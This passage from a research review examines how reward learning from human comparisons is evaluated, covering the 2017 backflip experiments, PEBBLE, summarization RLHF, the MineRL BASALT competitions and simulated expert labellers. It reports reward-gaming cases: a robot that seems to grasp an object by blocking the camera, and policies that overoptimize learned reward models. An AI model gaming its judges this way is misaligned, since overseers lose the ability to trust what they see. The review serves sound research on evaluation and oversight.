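The second behavior used Half-Cheetah, a two-legged simulated robot, which learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons in under an hour. The third was staying level with other cars in Enduro, a game where the usual aim is to pass them. Training took roughly 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames, less than a tenth of the experience agents had on the scored games. The agent stayed almost exactly level with moving cars for "a substantial fraction of the episode", but changes in the background confused it.

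The team could have measured part of the Enduro result. The contractors' instructions include an "even mode", in which the agent should avoid both passing and getting passed, and may also drive with no cars around. A program could have counted the passes in each direction. The count would have missed some of what the team wanted, since an agent alone on the road would get a perfect score, but readers could have compared it with results from other methods.

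Christiano and colleagues said they would evaluate unscored behaviors by asking a person how well the agent fulfilled a goal stated in ordinary language. The published evidence for these behaviors consists of videos and short descriptions. The paper reports no independent ratings and no success rates, such as the share of backflips that ended upright or the share of training runs that produced a backflip. The videos can show that an agent learned to do a backflip, but not how reliably the method produces that result.

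The evaluation was therefore no stricter than the 2013 evaluation of the Nexi robot, but the behaviors were much harder to learn. Nexi only had to choose among four moves, while Hopper had to coordinate its joints through a jump, a full rotation and a landing.

The authors gave the feedback for all three behaviors in the paper, although Leike and colleagues' announcement lists the backflip as an example of what a system can learn from a non-expert. The authors knew how the algorithm worked and could have adapted their answers to it, even unintentionally. Contractors without that knowledge had taught several scored tasks, so outsiders might well have managed to teach the backflip too, but the experiment didn't test this.

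### Why the paper needed both halves

The scored tasks alone couldn't rule out that the method depended on environments built around the goals the agent was learning. Game designers arrange levels so that progress brings points, and Burda and colleagues later showed how far an agent can get on that arrangement alone. The unscored behaviors are good evidence against this dependence. Nothing in Hopper's original task calls for a backflip. Driving level with other cars in Enduro even conflicts with the game's goal, so an agent that had picked up its goal from the game would have passed as many cars as it could.

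The unscored behaviors also required a different kind of judgment. On the scored tasks, contractors applied a rule written for them, whereas an author teaching the backflip had to recognize a good one, or at least a step toward one, in clips of a robot falling over. This made the backflip experiment much closer to the situation in which the method would be useful.

The three unscored behaviors alone would not have shown how many comparisons the method usually needs, how human answers compare with perfect ones, or which parts of the algorithm matter. They would also have given readers little reason to expect the method to work again. Researchers can measure the reward model's accuracy on held-back comparisons without a score, but this measure can be misleading. Rahtz found that correcting a mistake in the reward model stopped the agent from learning, although the model's predictions looked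 as accurate as before.

The scored and unscored experiments used the same parameters, so the scored results give some reason to expect similar reliability on unscored tasks, if the judgments are of similar quality. The quality of the judgments can matter a lot, as it did in Qbert, a game the algorithm could learn but people could not teach it from short clips.

The conference reviewers paid more attention to scale. One said the work applied existing systems to "much higher dimensional problems" and called it a trivial extension. Another found the contribution rather incremental because its main advance was applying deep reinforcement learning to more complex domains. The third recommended acceptance and expected the paper to attract a lot of attention. None of the three mentioned the backflip or the other unscored behaviors, or discussed whether the work had changed how researchers should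 test reward learning.

### The hand that only appeared to grasp

In an example from OpenAI's announcement, a robot only appeared to grasp an object because it had put its manipulator between the object and the camera. This false grasp would be hard to detect from the same videos that people had used to teach the robot.

Let $s_1$ be a situation in which the robot holds the object and $s_2$ one in which the manipulator is merely in front of it. The judge sees an image $O(s)$ of each situation $s$. If $O(s_1)=O(s_2)$, then for any third situation $s_3$,

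$$P(s_1 \succ s_3) = P(s_2 \succ s_3).$$

Nothing in the comparisons would train a reward model to give a real grasp a higher reward than an apparent one. The agent can then learn whichever is easier, probably the apparent grasp.

More comparisons can correct the Pong failure, because a judge can see that neither side is scoring and prefer a clip in which the agent does. They don't help when judges can't tell how far away objects are, because the same error affects each new answer. OpenAI therefore added thick white lines to the image, which made depth easier to estimate.

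A suitable hidden reward would have made the false grasp easy to detect. A simulator records where every object is, so a program could check whether the object moves with the hand. If the behavior has no score and people evaluate it from the same camera angle used in training, a hand that only appears to grasp the object passes both training and the test. The paper's three unscored behaviors were less prone to this error, because a side view of a backflip shows whether the robot rotates and lands. But the clips didn't show the torques, so a flip that looked graceful could require forces that would damage a real robot.

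A judge who knew that the view was inadequate could have answered "can't tell". The Atari contractors were asked to avoid that answer unless they were truly confused, and a person who is fooled by a false grasp isn't confused.

Automated judges have not solved this problem. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 27 AI evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. The researchers had labeled whether each camera view was sufficient to judge the task. None of the evaluators signaled when the view needed to judge the task was missing.

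## Judging success when there is no score

A researcher who teaches an agent a behavior without a coded reward still has to convince others that the agent learned it. Christiano and colleagues relied on videos in 2017, and robotics researchers have often done the same since. Researchers working on text and the organizers of two Minecraft competitions asked panels of people to judge the results.

### A backflip from 50 comparisons

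Four years after the first backflip, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, taught one to a simulated Hopper with 50 comparisons, where the 2017 team had used 900. They saved comparisons in two ways. Before asking for any judgments, they let the agent explore with a reward for reaching situations unlike those it had already been in. For a situation $s$ this reward was

$$r(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{k} \rVert,$$

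where $s^k$ is the $k$-th closest situation in the agent's stored experience. The first clips therefore showed a range of movements that a person could tell apart. Lee and colleagues also let the agent keep learning from old experience. Each time the reward model changed, the program recalculated the rewards for everything in storage, so the agent didn't train on outdated numbers.

With the same method, a cart learned to swing a pole from 50 comparisons and a four-legged robot learned to wave a front leg from 200. The clips lasted one second, and each behavior took at most an hour of human time.

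A fourth example shows why a score sometimes doesn't help. The two-legged Walker comes with a coded reward for walking, and an agent trained with that reward earned the maximum score while using only one leg. After 200 human comparisons, another agent walked on both legs. The coded reward couldn't have measured this improvement, because the one-legged agent already had the maximum score.

The researchers gave all the human feedback themselves and showed the results in still frames and videos, whereas they averaged over ten runs on the tasks that had scores. They also taught the same robot several variations, such as waving different legs or spinning in opposite directions, which makes it unlikely that the behaviors were accidents of training. The drop from 900 comparisons to 50 is harder to interpret because each team decided for itself what counted as a good backflip.

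Videos also don't show how often a method works. If a method produces a good backflip in one training run out of five, a researcher who makes ten runs has an 89% chance ($1-0.8^{10}$) of getting at least one good video.

### Who teaches the robots now

*LEMUR* (2026) cites earlier papers as precedent for having its researchers act as the teachers in an experiment with a simulated cheetah. One teacher favored fast running, and the other favored calm movement with little effort. Each made 200 comparisons in under 30 minutes. Training on the first teacher's answers produced long, bounding strides, and training on the second's produced a low, crouched gait. The paper reports the results as descriptions and pictures. It states that the teachers knew the task and the method, so the experiment shows that the approach is feasible but doesn't measure how non-experts would do.

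*Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) tested the learned behavior on a real drone. The drone learned the powerloop, a full vertical loop, from 1,000 comparisons by a human annotator. Long-exposure photographs show its path through the air, which is better evidence than a simulation because a real drone is subject to real physics. But no independent raters judged the flights, and the photographs don't show how often the drone succeeded. For the simulated flights, the researchers showed the run with the highest reward.

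The researchers also compared the annotator's choices with those implied by a hand-written reward for the same maneuver. Excluding ties, the choices matched in 561 of 924 pairs, or 60.7%, when chance would give about half. Using that reward to check the annotator would have meant counting nearly four in ten answers as wrong. The researchers concluded that the annotator's choices contained information the reward lacked. Some of the disagreement may also be ordinary inconsistency, which a second annotator could have helped to measure.

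Other recent studies did recruit outsiders, but for tasks with a coded reward or a known goal, while researchers taught the behaviors that had no score. In *PAWS* (2026), ten people who weren't authors made 500 comparisons for each of two standard robot-arm tasks, pressing a button and opening a door. In *CRED* (2026), volunteers taught preferences that the researchers had specified beforehand, such as not passing over electronics on a table. The researchers measured how closely the learned reward matched the intended one, and also ran the learned preferences on physical robots.

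A hidden reward is a poor standard for judging people's taste, because any disagreement with it looks like a mistake. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight participants often gave different ratings to runs with similar returns under the coded reward. Agents trained on their ratings did slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ratings, which the paper attributes to human noise. Noise may be the cause, but the participants may also have seen differences that the return doesn't measure. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that its expert users had error rates of 12.8% with ordinary pairs and 10.8% with a new interface, but calculating an error rate requires assuming that each comparison has a correct answer.

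Robotics researchers have used independent panels to judge robot behavior. *Hand-centric Human-to-Robot Trajectory Transfer from Video Demonstrations via Object Category-agnostic Temporal Localization* (2026) compares two ways of producing robot demonstrations, one from videos of human hands and one from a person steering the robot. Ten participants judged pairs of clips without knowing which method had produced which, and at least six people saw each clip. They preferred the video-based method in about 70% of pairs, or 80% excluding ties. The clips showed only successful runs, so the result reflects how well the robot moved, not how often it failed. Researchers could judge backflips the same way at modest cost.

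### Summaries that people preferred

No program can reliably measure how good a summary is, but researchers have long scored summaries with ROUGE, a program that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) could therefore test both ROUGE and a learned reward against the same human judgments.

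They took posts from the website Reddit, along with the short summaries the posters had written, and collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries. The policy was a language model, and the reward model gave one number to each complete summary. For a post $x$ and a summary $y$, the language model trained to maximize

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)},$$

where $r$ is the reward model, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ is the model before this training began. The second term lowers the reward for summaries that the original model would have been unlikely to write. It keeps the policy close to the kinds of summaries that people had judged, where the reward model is more trustworthy. A larger $\beta$ holds it closer.

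Stiennon and colleagues trained summarization models of two sizes using rewards learned from human comparisons. People preferred the smaller model's summaries to the ones posters had written of their own posts 61% of the time. For a model ten times its size, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

Part of the trained models' advantage came from writing longer summaries, which can cover more of a post. Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted people's choices from which system wrote each summary and the ratio of the lengths, then used it to estimate those choices for summaries of equal length. The preference for the trained models fell by about five percentage points, but the larger trained model still won about 65% of the time.

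ROUGE matched human judgments about 57% of the time on summaries from the imitation models. On the better summaries from the model trained on human feedback, the rate fell to about 50%, no better than chance.

The researchers then tested what happens when a system optimizes for each measure. They generated up to 2,048 summaries of a post and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, selection by ROUGE stopped improving the summaries sooner than selection by the reward model did, and at a much lower level of human preference. But when the researchers trained policies harder against an early version of the reward model, people liked the summaries more at first and then less, until the model's predictions were negatively correlated with people's preferences. The researchers detected this failure by collecting new human judgments, which served the same purpose as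 a hidden reward on a scored task.

Human-written references can also be poor targets. On news articles, people rated the first three sentences of the article 6.23 out of 7 and the reference summary 5.54. The researchers examined 20 cases where people strongly preferred the first three sentences. Thirteen of the reference summaries left out a key point, and ten contained information that wasn't in the article.

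The judges were not independent of the researchers. In an earlier OpenAI project, people had given high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor, so Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers, gave them regular feedback and dismissed the weakest. On one set of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The 61% result therefore measures success by the researchers' idea of a good summary. The team was open about this, defining the task as writing summaries that are good "according to our judgments".

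### Minecraft without a reward function

The MineRL BASALT competitions of 2021 and 2022 used human judgment to evaluate agents acting in Minecraft. According to *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021), the organizers chose four tasks for which they expected rewards to be hard to code. The tasks were to find a cave, build a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it, pen animals beside a village house, and build a new house in the style of the village. Judges received the same task descriptions as the entrants, who could use any method.

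Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how the competition used judges' comparisons to rank agents. A judge watched two agents attempt the same task from the same starting point and chose the better one. The TrueSkill rating system used the results to estimate each agent's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate. A win raises an agent's rating, and ratings change more when they are more uncertain.

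To combine the four tasks, the organizers converted each rating $x$ to

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x-\mu}{\max(\sigma,1)},$$

where $\mu$ is the average rating on that task and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. They then averaged over the tasks. The lower limit of 1 matters when all the agents perform alike. If the spread is only 0.1, an agent 0.2 above average would otherwise get 2 points for a trivial lead, and with the limit it gets 0.2.

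The three winners in 2021 scored 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, so close that Shah and colleagues thought a second evaluation might change their order. The first, KAIROS, combined hand-written rules with learned navigation and a program trained on about 82,000 labeled images to recognize caves, water and animals. It won because of its performance on the waterfall task. The second, obsidian, learned only by imitating recordings of human players.

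The third team, NotYourRL, tried a reward model based on comparisons but had no time to collect them from people. Its program ranked human play above the agent's play, the agent's play above random play, and later clips above earlier ones. The reward model predicted these labels with over 80% accuracy on every task, but a model can learn to recognize human play without learning what makes a good waterfall. Training the agent with the reward model brought no visible improvement, and the team submitted an agent trained by imitation instead.

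In 2022 the organizers recruited judges through Amazon's crowdsourcing service and added two expert human players for reference. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, report these average scores:

| Player | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Two human experts | Ordinary play | 2.43 and 2.17 |
| GoUp, first place | Hand-written scripts, image recognition and learned movement | 0.73 |
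| UniTeam, second place | Finds a similar moment in human recordings and copies the actions | 0.13 |
| voggite, third place | Imitation with more weight on rare, important actions | 0.06 |
| Organizers' baseline | Plain imitation | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | Imitation and a reward model fitted to human comparisons | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | Aimed to add a reward model to imitation | −0.38 |
| Random agent | Random actions | −1.35 |

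GoUp was closer to the baseline than to the weaker human. The two teams that worked on learning from comparisons finished slightly below the baseline. This is weak evidence against the method, because each entry had at most ten hours of human feedback and four days of computing for all four tasks, and KABasalt's main contribution was making existing software work together. The results are also from 2022, so they don't show how well current agents play.

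Without a score, entrants struggled to tell whether a change had helped. The public leaderboard in 2021 had too few judgments to guide them, and its order was completely different from the final one. For 2022 the organizers added an introductory task, making a diamond shovel, which had a coded reward and gave entrants a scored task for practice.

### What each procedure costs and misses

| Procedure | Cost | Errors it can miss |
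|---|---|---|
| Author's video | Little beyond the training itself | Failed runs, and a standard of success that only the researchers share |
| Blind pairwise judgment | About five minutes per answer in BASALT | Failure by both agents, and biases that judges share |
| Written checklist | Judging time, plus the work of writing and testing questions | Faults that nobody thought to list |
| Success after use | Users' time, and any damage a failure causes | Harm that appears later or affects someone else |

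The 2022 BASALT evaluation took 273 hours of judging and cost $14,849, or almost $5 for each of the 3,049 usable answers. These figures come from *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), which presents the competition's recordings and judgments as a dataset. The organizers discarded another 417 answers as low-quality, often after reading the reasons judges had to give for their choices. *RobotArena ∞* (2025), which uses blind comparisons to evaluate robots, found that requiring a written reason made judgments more accurate.

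Comparisons show which agent did better, but not whether either completed the task. One BASALT judge chose a player who "didn't finish the tasks" because that player could at least move around. Between 28% and 44% of answers in 2022 were draws, depending on the task, and a draw can mean two successes or two failures. The scores also depend on which agents took part, so GoUp's score of 0.73 doesn't show that it was better than the 2021 winner, which scored 0.67.

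The BASALT judges also answered specific questions, such as whether the player had created a waterfall and which player had chosen the better place for it. GoUp made waterfalls almost as often as people did but chose worse locations and took worse pictures, which a simple test of success would have missed. Specific questions can mislead too. The random agent did well on avoiding harm to the village, presumably because it accomplished so little.

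Researchers could answer some of these questions with code. A program with access to the game's data could count the animals in a pen, but it would be hard to write one that judges which house better matches the village. Even when a task has no coded reward, a program may be able to check parts of it, and researchers can use human judgment for the rest.

Testing a result in use would mean giving it to someone who needs it. A player could try to breed animals in the finished pen, or a reader could act on a summary without seeing the post. Stiennon and colleagues came close to the second test by asking labelers to write down what they understood from each summary before seeing the post. This revealed ambiguities that people might miss once they knew the full story. But the final judgment was still a comparison, and nobody had to rely on the summary.

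### When the teachers are also the graders

If the same people train and grade an agent, their mistakes can raise its grade. Suppose two agents are equally good, but one has learned a habit that its judges overrate by one unit of reward. By the Bradley-Terry formula, that agent wins $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%, of comparisons, while judges without the bias would split evenly. Collecting more answers from the biased judges makes the 73% estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

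Hiding which agent is which doesn't remove this error, because the judges are responding to the habit itself. A separate panel can help if its members don't share the bias. In BASALT, for example, the crowdworkers who graded the agents hadn't trained them. But even a new panel would need another camera view, or someone who tries to take the object from the robot, to see that the robot only appears to grasp it.

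Human panels have not become the usual standard of evidence for agents that act. The BEDD benchmark requires human judges for final evaluations, but the robot studies of 2025 and 2026 still rely on the researchers' own pictures for unscored behaviors. Cost is one reason. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) describes a benchmark that uses simulated experts to avoid expensive human feedback. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) want robots to serve people with different preferences, but they tested their method on simulated locomotion, with artificial errors added to the answers.

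## Simulated experts after 2017 and what they leave out

Simulated experts did not become rarer in tests of reward learning after the 2017 experiments. Programs that read a hidden reward still answer most of the comparisons in published experiments with agents, including some experiments by members of the 2017 team. More recently, several groups have measured how far these answers differ from human ones.

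### Nine games and a set of robot tasks

In 2018, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues published *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Three of its six authors had worked on the 2017 paper. The team had agents begin by imitating recorded human play, so that even the first clips would be worth comparing, and tested the method on nine Atari games. In most of the experiments, a program compared the clips by game score. People compared clips in a separate set of trials, but nobody taught an unscored behavior like the backflip.

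Ibarz and colleagues used the hidden score to test reward models as well as to rank methods. They took a finished reward model, stopped updating it and trained a new agent on it. In some games, the agent collected more and more predicted reward while its actual score stayed low or fell. Without a score, someone would have had to notice this by watching the agent play.

PEBBLE, the 2021 method that taught a backflip from 50 comparisons, divided the work the same way. The researchers taught the unscored behaviors themselves, but their main results come from coded tasks with simulated walking robots and robot arms. They used these tasks to measure success, and a program picked the clip with the larger total hidden reward.

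Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, called the human trials in earlier papers "cursory". Researchers usually ran them only on their own new method, so readers couldn't tell whether its advantage over older methods would hold with human judges. Christiano and colleagues had at least run human trials on all 15 of their scored tasks, but later researchers dropped most of the human judges while continuing to use hidden rewards.

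### Five kinds of imperfect expert

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) turned the simulated expert into a shared benchmark, *B-Pref*. They chose not to use people because human input takes too long when there are many algorithms to test, and because nobody has access to a person's reward function to score the agent against. But they also considered perfect simulated experts unrealistic, so they designed a program whose answers are imperfect in adjustable ways.

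Let $r_t$ be the hidden reward at step $t$ of a clip with $H$ steps. The program gives the clip a weighted total,

$$G = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t,$$

and picks clip 1 over clip 2 with probability

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(G_1-G_2)}}.$$

If $\beta$ is very large, the program always picks the higher total, and if $\beta$ is zero, it picks either option with equal probability. A $\gamma$ below 1 gives less weight to earlier steps.

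Suppose clip A earns 10 points in the first of its three steps and nothing afterward, while clip B earns 9 points, all in its last step. The perfect expert picks A. The other experts respond as follows.

| Simulated expert | Departure from perfect answers | Answer to the example |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | Chooses by the probability formula with $\beta = 1$ | A, 73% of the time |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to later steps, with $\gamma = 0.9$ | B, since A's total shrinks to 8.1 |
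| Mistake | Reverses 10% of its answers | A, 90% of the time |
| Skip | Discards a pair if neither total reaches a threshold | No answer, if the threshold is 12 |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the totals differ by less than a threshold | A tie, if the threshold is 2 |

Skipping a comparison or declaring a tie is hardly an error. On the difficult task of teaching a four-legged robot to walk, agents learned more from the expert that skipped comparisons and the expert that declared ties than from the perfect expert. This is probably because a forced choice between two almost equal clips turns a trivial difference into a definite preference.

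Agents often did badly with the experts that could give wrong answers. The result for the stochastic expert is more surprising, because that expert chooses by exactly the formula that the reward model assumes. However, using the right formula for the expert's errors does not recover the information lost to them.

Lee and colleagues tested one departure at a time, on four tasks with ten runs per condition, and conceded that no single one may match real human behavior. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, reversed between 10% and 40% of a program's answers, but concentrated the errors where a person might plausibly make them, for example on pairs of similar clips. They tested RIME, an algorithm designed to find and remove wrong answers scattered at random. In most settings with concentrated errors, algorithms that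 made no attempt to remove wrong answers could do better than RIME. Researchers who test only with random mistakes could therefore choose the wrong algorithm.

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, simulated a contrary expert, who consistently prefers the worse clip. Their algorithm learns how far to trust each expert and reverses the answers of those it distrusts most. With one contrary expert among four, it succeeded about 85% of the time on a robot-arm task, while PEBBLE, which weights all experts equally, stayed near zero. A contrary expert could be more useful than one who answers at random. With 500 comparisons from a panel of five, a walking agent earned a return of 533 when the panel had two reliable experts, two random ones and a contrary one, and 263 when a third random expert replaced the contrary one.

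This works because the simulation has a single hidden reward, so anyone who consistently disagrees with it must be wrong. Real people who disagree may just want different things. Hosseini and colleagues warn that their algorithm could then reverse a dissenter's answers and override valid preferences.

### A reward model in the human's place

A summary or a chatbot's answer has no game score to hide, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the human with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels. Gao and colleagues then optimized a language model against each small reward model and used the large one to measure whether the answers had really improved.

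They described the results with a curve. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original, a measure of how far its answers have moved from what it would have written before. When they generated $n$ answers and kept the one that the small model rated highest, the large model's score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d),$$

where $a$ describes the early gains and $b$ how quickly they wear off. The score peaks at $d = a/2b$ and is back where it started at $d = a/b$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, for example, the improvement reaches 1.25 at $d = 2.5$ and has vanished by $d = 5$. For reinforcement learning they found a similar curve, $R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$.

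Stiennon and colleagues had already seen this rise and fall in their summaries, but they had to collect new human judgments for each point they measured. Gao and colleagues had a program that could label and score as many answers as they wanted, so they could work out how the curve depends on the size of the reward model and the amount of data.

The large reward model is still a poor stand-in for a person in some ways. It always gives the same answer the same score, and it is the same kind of neural network as the small models trained on its scores. It may therefore be easier to imitate than a person, and it may share weaknesses with those models that people don't have. The curves are good evidence of how one network goes wrong when it imitates another, but weaker evidence of how fast a reward model fitted to people would fail.

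### Six recent papers

Three more papers use simulated answers in different ways. In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, Dong, He and colleagues (2026) trained agents to pick up new tasks from a few comparisons. They call the approach reward-free because the learner never sees a reward. A hidden reward can still generate the comparisons and measure the results, a practice they describe as standard in the field.

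In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) tried to learn both the direction and the strength of each preference. One clue to strength is response time, since people tend to answer faster when they have a clear favorite. In their synthetic experiments, a program generated both the choices and the response times.

In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) started from ten comparisons. They used a video model to find other clips that resembled those already compared, and passed the labels on to thousands of new pairs.

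The table adds three papers mentioned earlier. It is a sample, not a census.

| Paper | Who answered | How the researchers scored success |
|---|---|---|
| Luu and colleagues | A program on seven of the eight main datasets and people on one; people also in an extra test and on a real robot | Coded return or success rate |
| Hosseini and colleagues | Several programs, some random or contrary | True return or success rate |
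| Li and colleagues | A program with added errors; language models in one part | True return |
| Kim and colleagues | 30 scripted users who rated single clips as good or bad | Each scripted user's own formula |
| Dong and colleagues | A program | The hidden reward |
| Kaufmann and colleagues, *ResponseRank* | Programs in the synthetic and control tasks, human annotators for language | Accuracy in predicting choices and, where the true values were known, in recovering the strength of preferences |

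The sample leans toward papers that propose or test algorithms, where simulated experts are most useful. The drone and cheetah experiments described earlier, from 2025 and 2026, used human judges. But Metcalf and colleagues looked at the field more broadly and also found that most work on reward learning for agents relied on simulated answers.

Kim and colleagues' scripted users show that a simulation can include real disagreement. Each user gives its own weights to three qualities, such as steadiness and energy efficiency, and calls a clip good if its weighted score exceeds 0.5. No user is wrong, and an agent succeeds if it pleases the users it serves. However, all the users of a given robot care about the same three qualities. Real users might object to a robot's noise, or to something nobody had thought to include. The researchers leave tests with real people to future work.

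### People and programs side by side

Metcalf and colleagues made the most thorough comparison. They taught a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk and run, once with answers from a program and once with answers from a crowd of 2,033 people in 46 countries. Fifty people judged each pair of clips, and the majority answer became the label. Each agent learned from 1,000 labeled pairs, collected in ten rounds, and kept training long after the last round. The table gives each agent's return as a share of the return of an agent trained directly on the coded reward.

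| Task | People, until the last round | Program, until the last round | People, afterward | Program, afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

While feedback continued, its source made almost no difference to the agents' performance. After the final round, agents taught by the program did better than the others on every task, with the largest gap on standing.

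The crowd had an advantage at the very beginning of training. In a separate test, the crowd and the program labeled the same clips of an untrained robot, and agents trained briefly on each set of labels. The agents taught by people did better on all three tasks, with 0.87 against 0.69 on walking, for example. The crowd and the program had agreed on only 58% to 75% of the pairs. Metcalf and colleagues think the crowd's labels were better because people often declared a tie between two clips of a flailing robot, while the program always chose a winner. In B-Pref's experiments three years earlier, a simulated expert that declared ties had also taught the four-legged robot better than the perfect one.

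The later gap is harder to explain. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people struggle to guide an agent once both clips look nearly right. But agreement among the judges rose from about 0.1 to 0.45 during training, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and one would not expect that if the choices were getting harder. The crowd's reward models may instead have had flaws that further comparisons would have corrected. The agents trained for 310,000 steps, more than half of the total, after the last round of comparisons.

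The evaluation also favors the simulated expert, because the coded reward used to score the agents also generated the expert's answers. Agents trained by people with a slightly different idea of good standing would have scored lower. The score can also miss things a viewer would notice at once. For example, one agent that people had taught to walk was running, with both feet off the ground.

Luu and colleagues report a smaller difference. Agents trained on human answers scored 75.5 on average, and agents trained on a program's answers scored 78.6. They mention six datasets in the text but list seven in the table, and both averages are correct for seven. The entire difference comes from two datasets with a walking robot, where those trained on human answers scored 6.9 and 17.3 points lower. On the other five datasets, the agents trained on human answers averaged slightly higher, at 75.6 against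 75.2.

Two of the seven rows look suspicious. The program has the same result, 57.6 with a spread of 5.4, for sliding a plate and for sweeping a puck into a hole. The human results are 55.9 and 56.8, both with a spread of 11.3. Elsewhere in the paper, the program's result for the puck task has a spread of 7.4, so a number may have ended up in the wrong row. Leaving out both rows would widen the gap only slightly, from about 3 points to 4.

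More importantly, the comparison leaves out a dataset of a hopping robot. Luu and colleagues had used human answers for that dataset from the start because a program's answers didn't work, even in large numbers. Including it might have reduced or reversed the difference.

The scores are also a weaker measure of the judges than they seem, because these agents learned from fixed recordings, many of competent behavior, and could do well by staying close to them. On the walking dataset with the largest gap between judges, agents scored 108.1 with the program's answers and 90.8 with human ones, while agents trained on the same recordings with every reward set to zero scored 100.7. The reward learned from people was apparently worse than none on this dataset. On the others, the gap between judges was small.

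Neither comparison captures everything that can go wrong with human judges. In *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues list fatigue, distraction, delays, misunderstood instructions and repeatedly clicking the same answer. A program with a 10% error rate doesn't make more mistakes as the hours pass, and it doesn't misunderstand the task. Human judges may also disagree with the researchers who hire them. In one language study the paper cites, hired workers agreed with the researchers on 38% of judgments about sentiment and 46% about summaries. The researchers agreed with each other only 60% of the time on a small subset, so much of this disagreement probably reflects how hard the questions were.

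### Two clips that each cost five points

Simulated experts can also differ from people in what they compare. Most compare the partial returns of clips, while people seem to consider where a clip leads as well.

Suppose a delivery robot is 10 steps from its goal and loses 1 point for every step until it arrives. In clip A it takes five steps toward the goal, and in clip B it takes five steps away from it. The robot loses 5 points in each clip without reaching the goal, so the partial returns are equal. A person would pick clip A, but the Bradley-Terry formula gives each clip a 50% chance of being preferred.

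Regret, the alternative measure, takes the rest of the journey into account. Let $V^*(s)$ be the best total the robot can still achieve from situation $s$. In this example it is minus the distance to the goal. If actions have predictable effects, the regret of a clip that starts at $s_0$ and ends at $s_H$ is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \left(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_H)\right).$$

A clip's regret is the amount by which it has worsened the best achievable result. Clip A ends 5 steps from the goal, so its regret is $-10-(-5-5) = 0$. Clip B ends 15 steps away, so its regret is $-10-(-5-15) = 10$. If the chance of choosing a clip depends on the difference in regret, a judge picks clip A with probability $1/(1+e^{-10})$, which is more than 99.99%.

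Knox and colleagues found in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that human comparisons fit regret better than partial return. Reward functions fitted on the assumption that people judge by regret also led to behavior that matched human preferences better. They proved that, with unlimited data, comparisons based on regret are enough to recover a reward equivalent to the true one, while comparisons based on partial return can fail to do this in several kinds of task. In the delivery robot example, if no clip reaches the goal, all clips of equal length tie, so the answers contain no information about where the goal is.

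None of B-Pref's imperfect experts would fix this. Every step carries the same penalty, so the myopic expert's weighted totals are equal too. The expert that recognizes ties would declare a tie, and the expert that skips poor clips would discard the pair. The others would have no reason to prefer clip A. Human judges had already judged differently in 2017, when they rewarded drivers in Enduro for gaining on the car ahead.

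In many benchmarks the problem is smaller than in this example. B-Pref's tasks have dense rewards, which give the agent credit for progress at nearly every step, so the clip that leads to a better outcome usually also has the higher partial return. The problem is largest in tasks where only the final result counts. Rewards for these tasks are also the easiest to write, since the code only has to detect success.

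Regret is also an incomplete account of human judgment. It measures a clip against the best possible continuation, which assumes that the agent can carry it out. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly affected their preferences. For example, a judge might approve of a robot taking a shortcut along a ledge only if they think it has good balance. Simple interventions changed these beliefs, so what researchers tell judges about an agent can change the judges' answers.

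A simulated expert that adds up Markov rewards, which depend only on the current situation and action, can't represent every goal. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that for some tasks no such reward exists. Suppose a robot passes two doors and must go the same way at both, either left or right. If always going left and always going right are both to be optimal, left and right must earn the same reward at each door. But then going left at one door and right at the other is also optimal, which the task forbids. A reward that also depended on the choice at the first door would solve the problem. A benchmark built on ordinary coded rewards never includes such a task, so it can't show whether a method would cope with one.

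### What simulated answers make affordable

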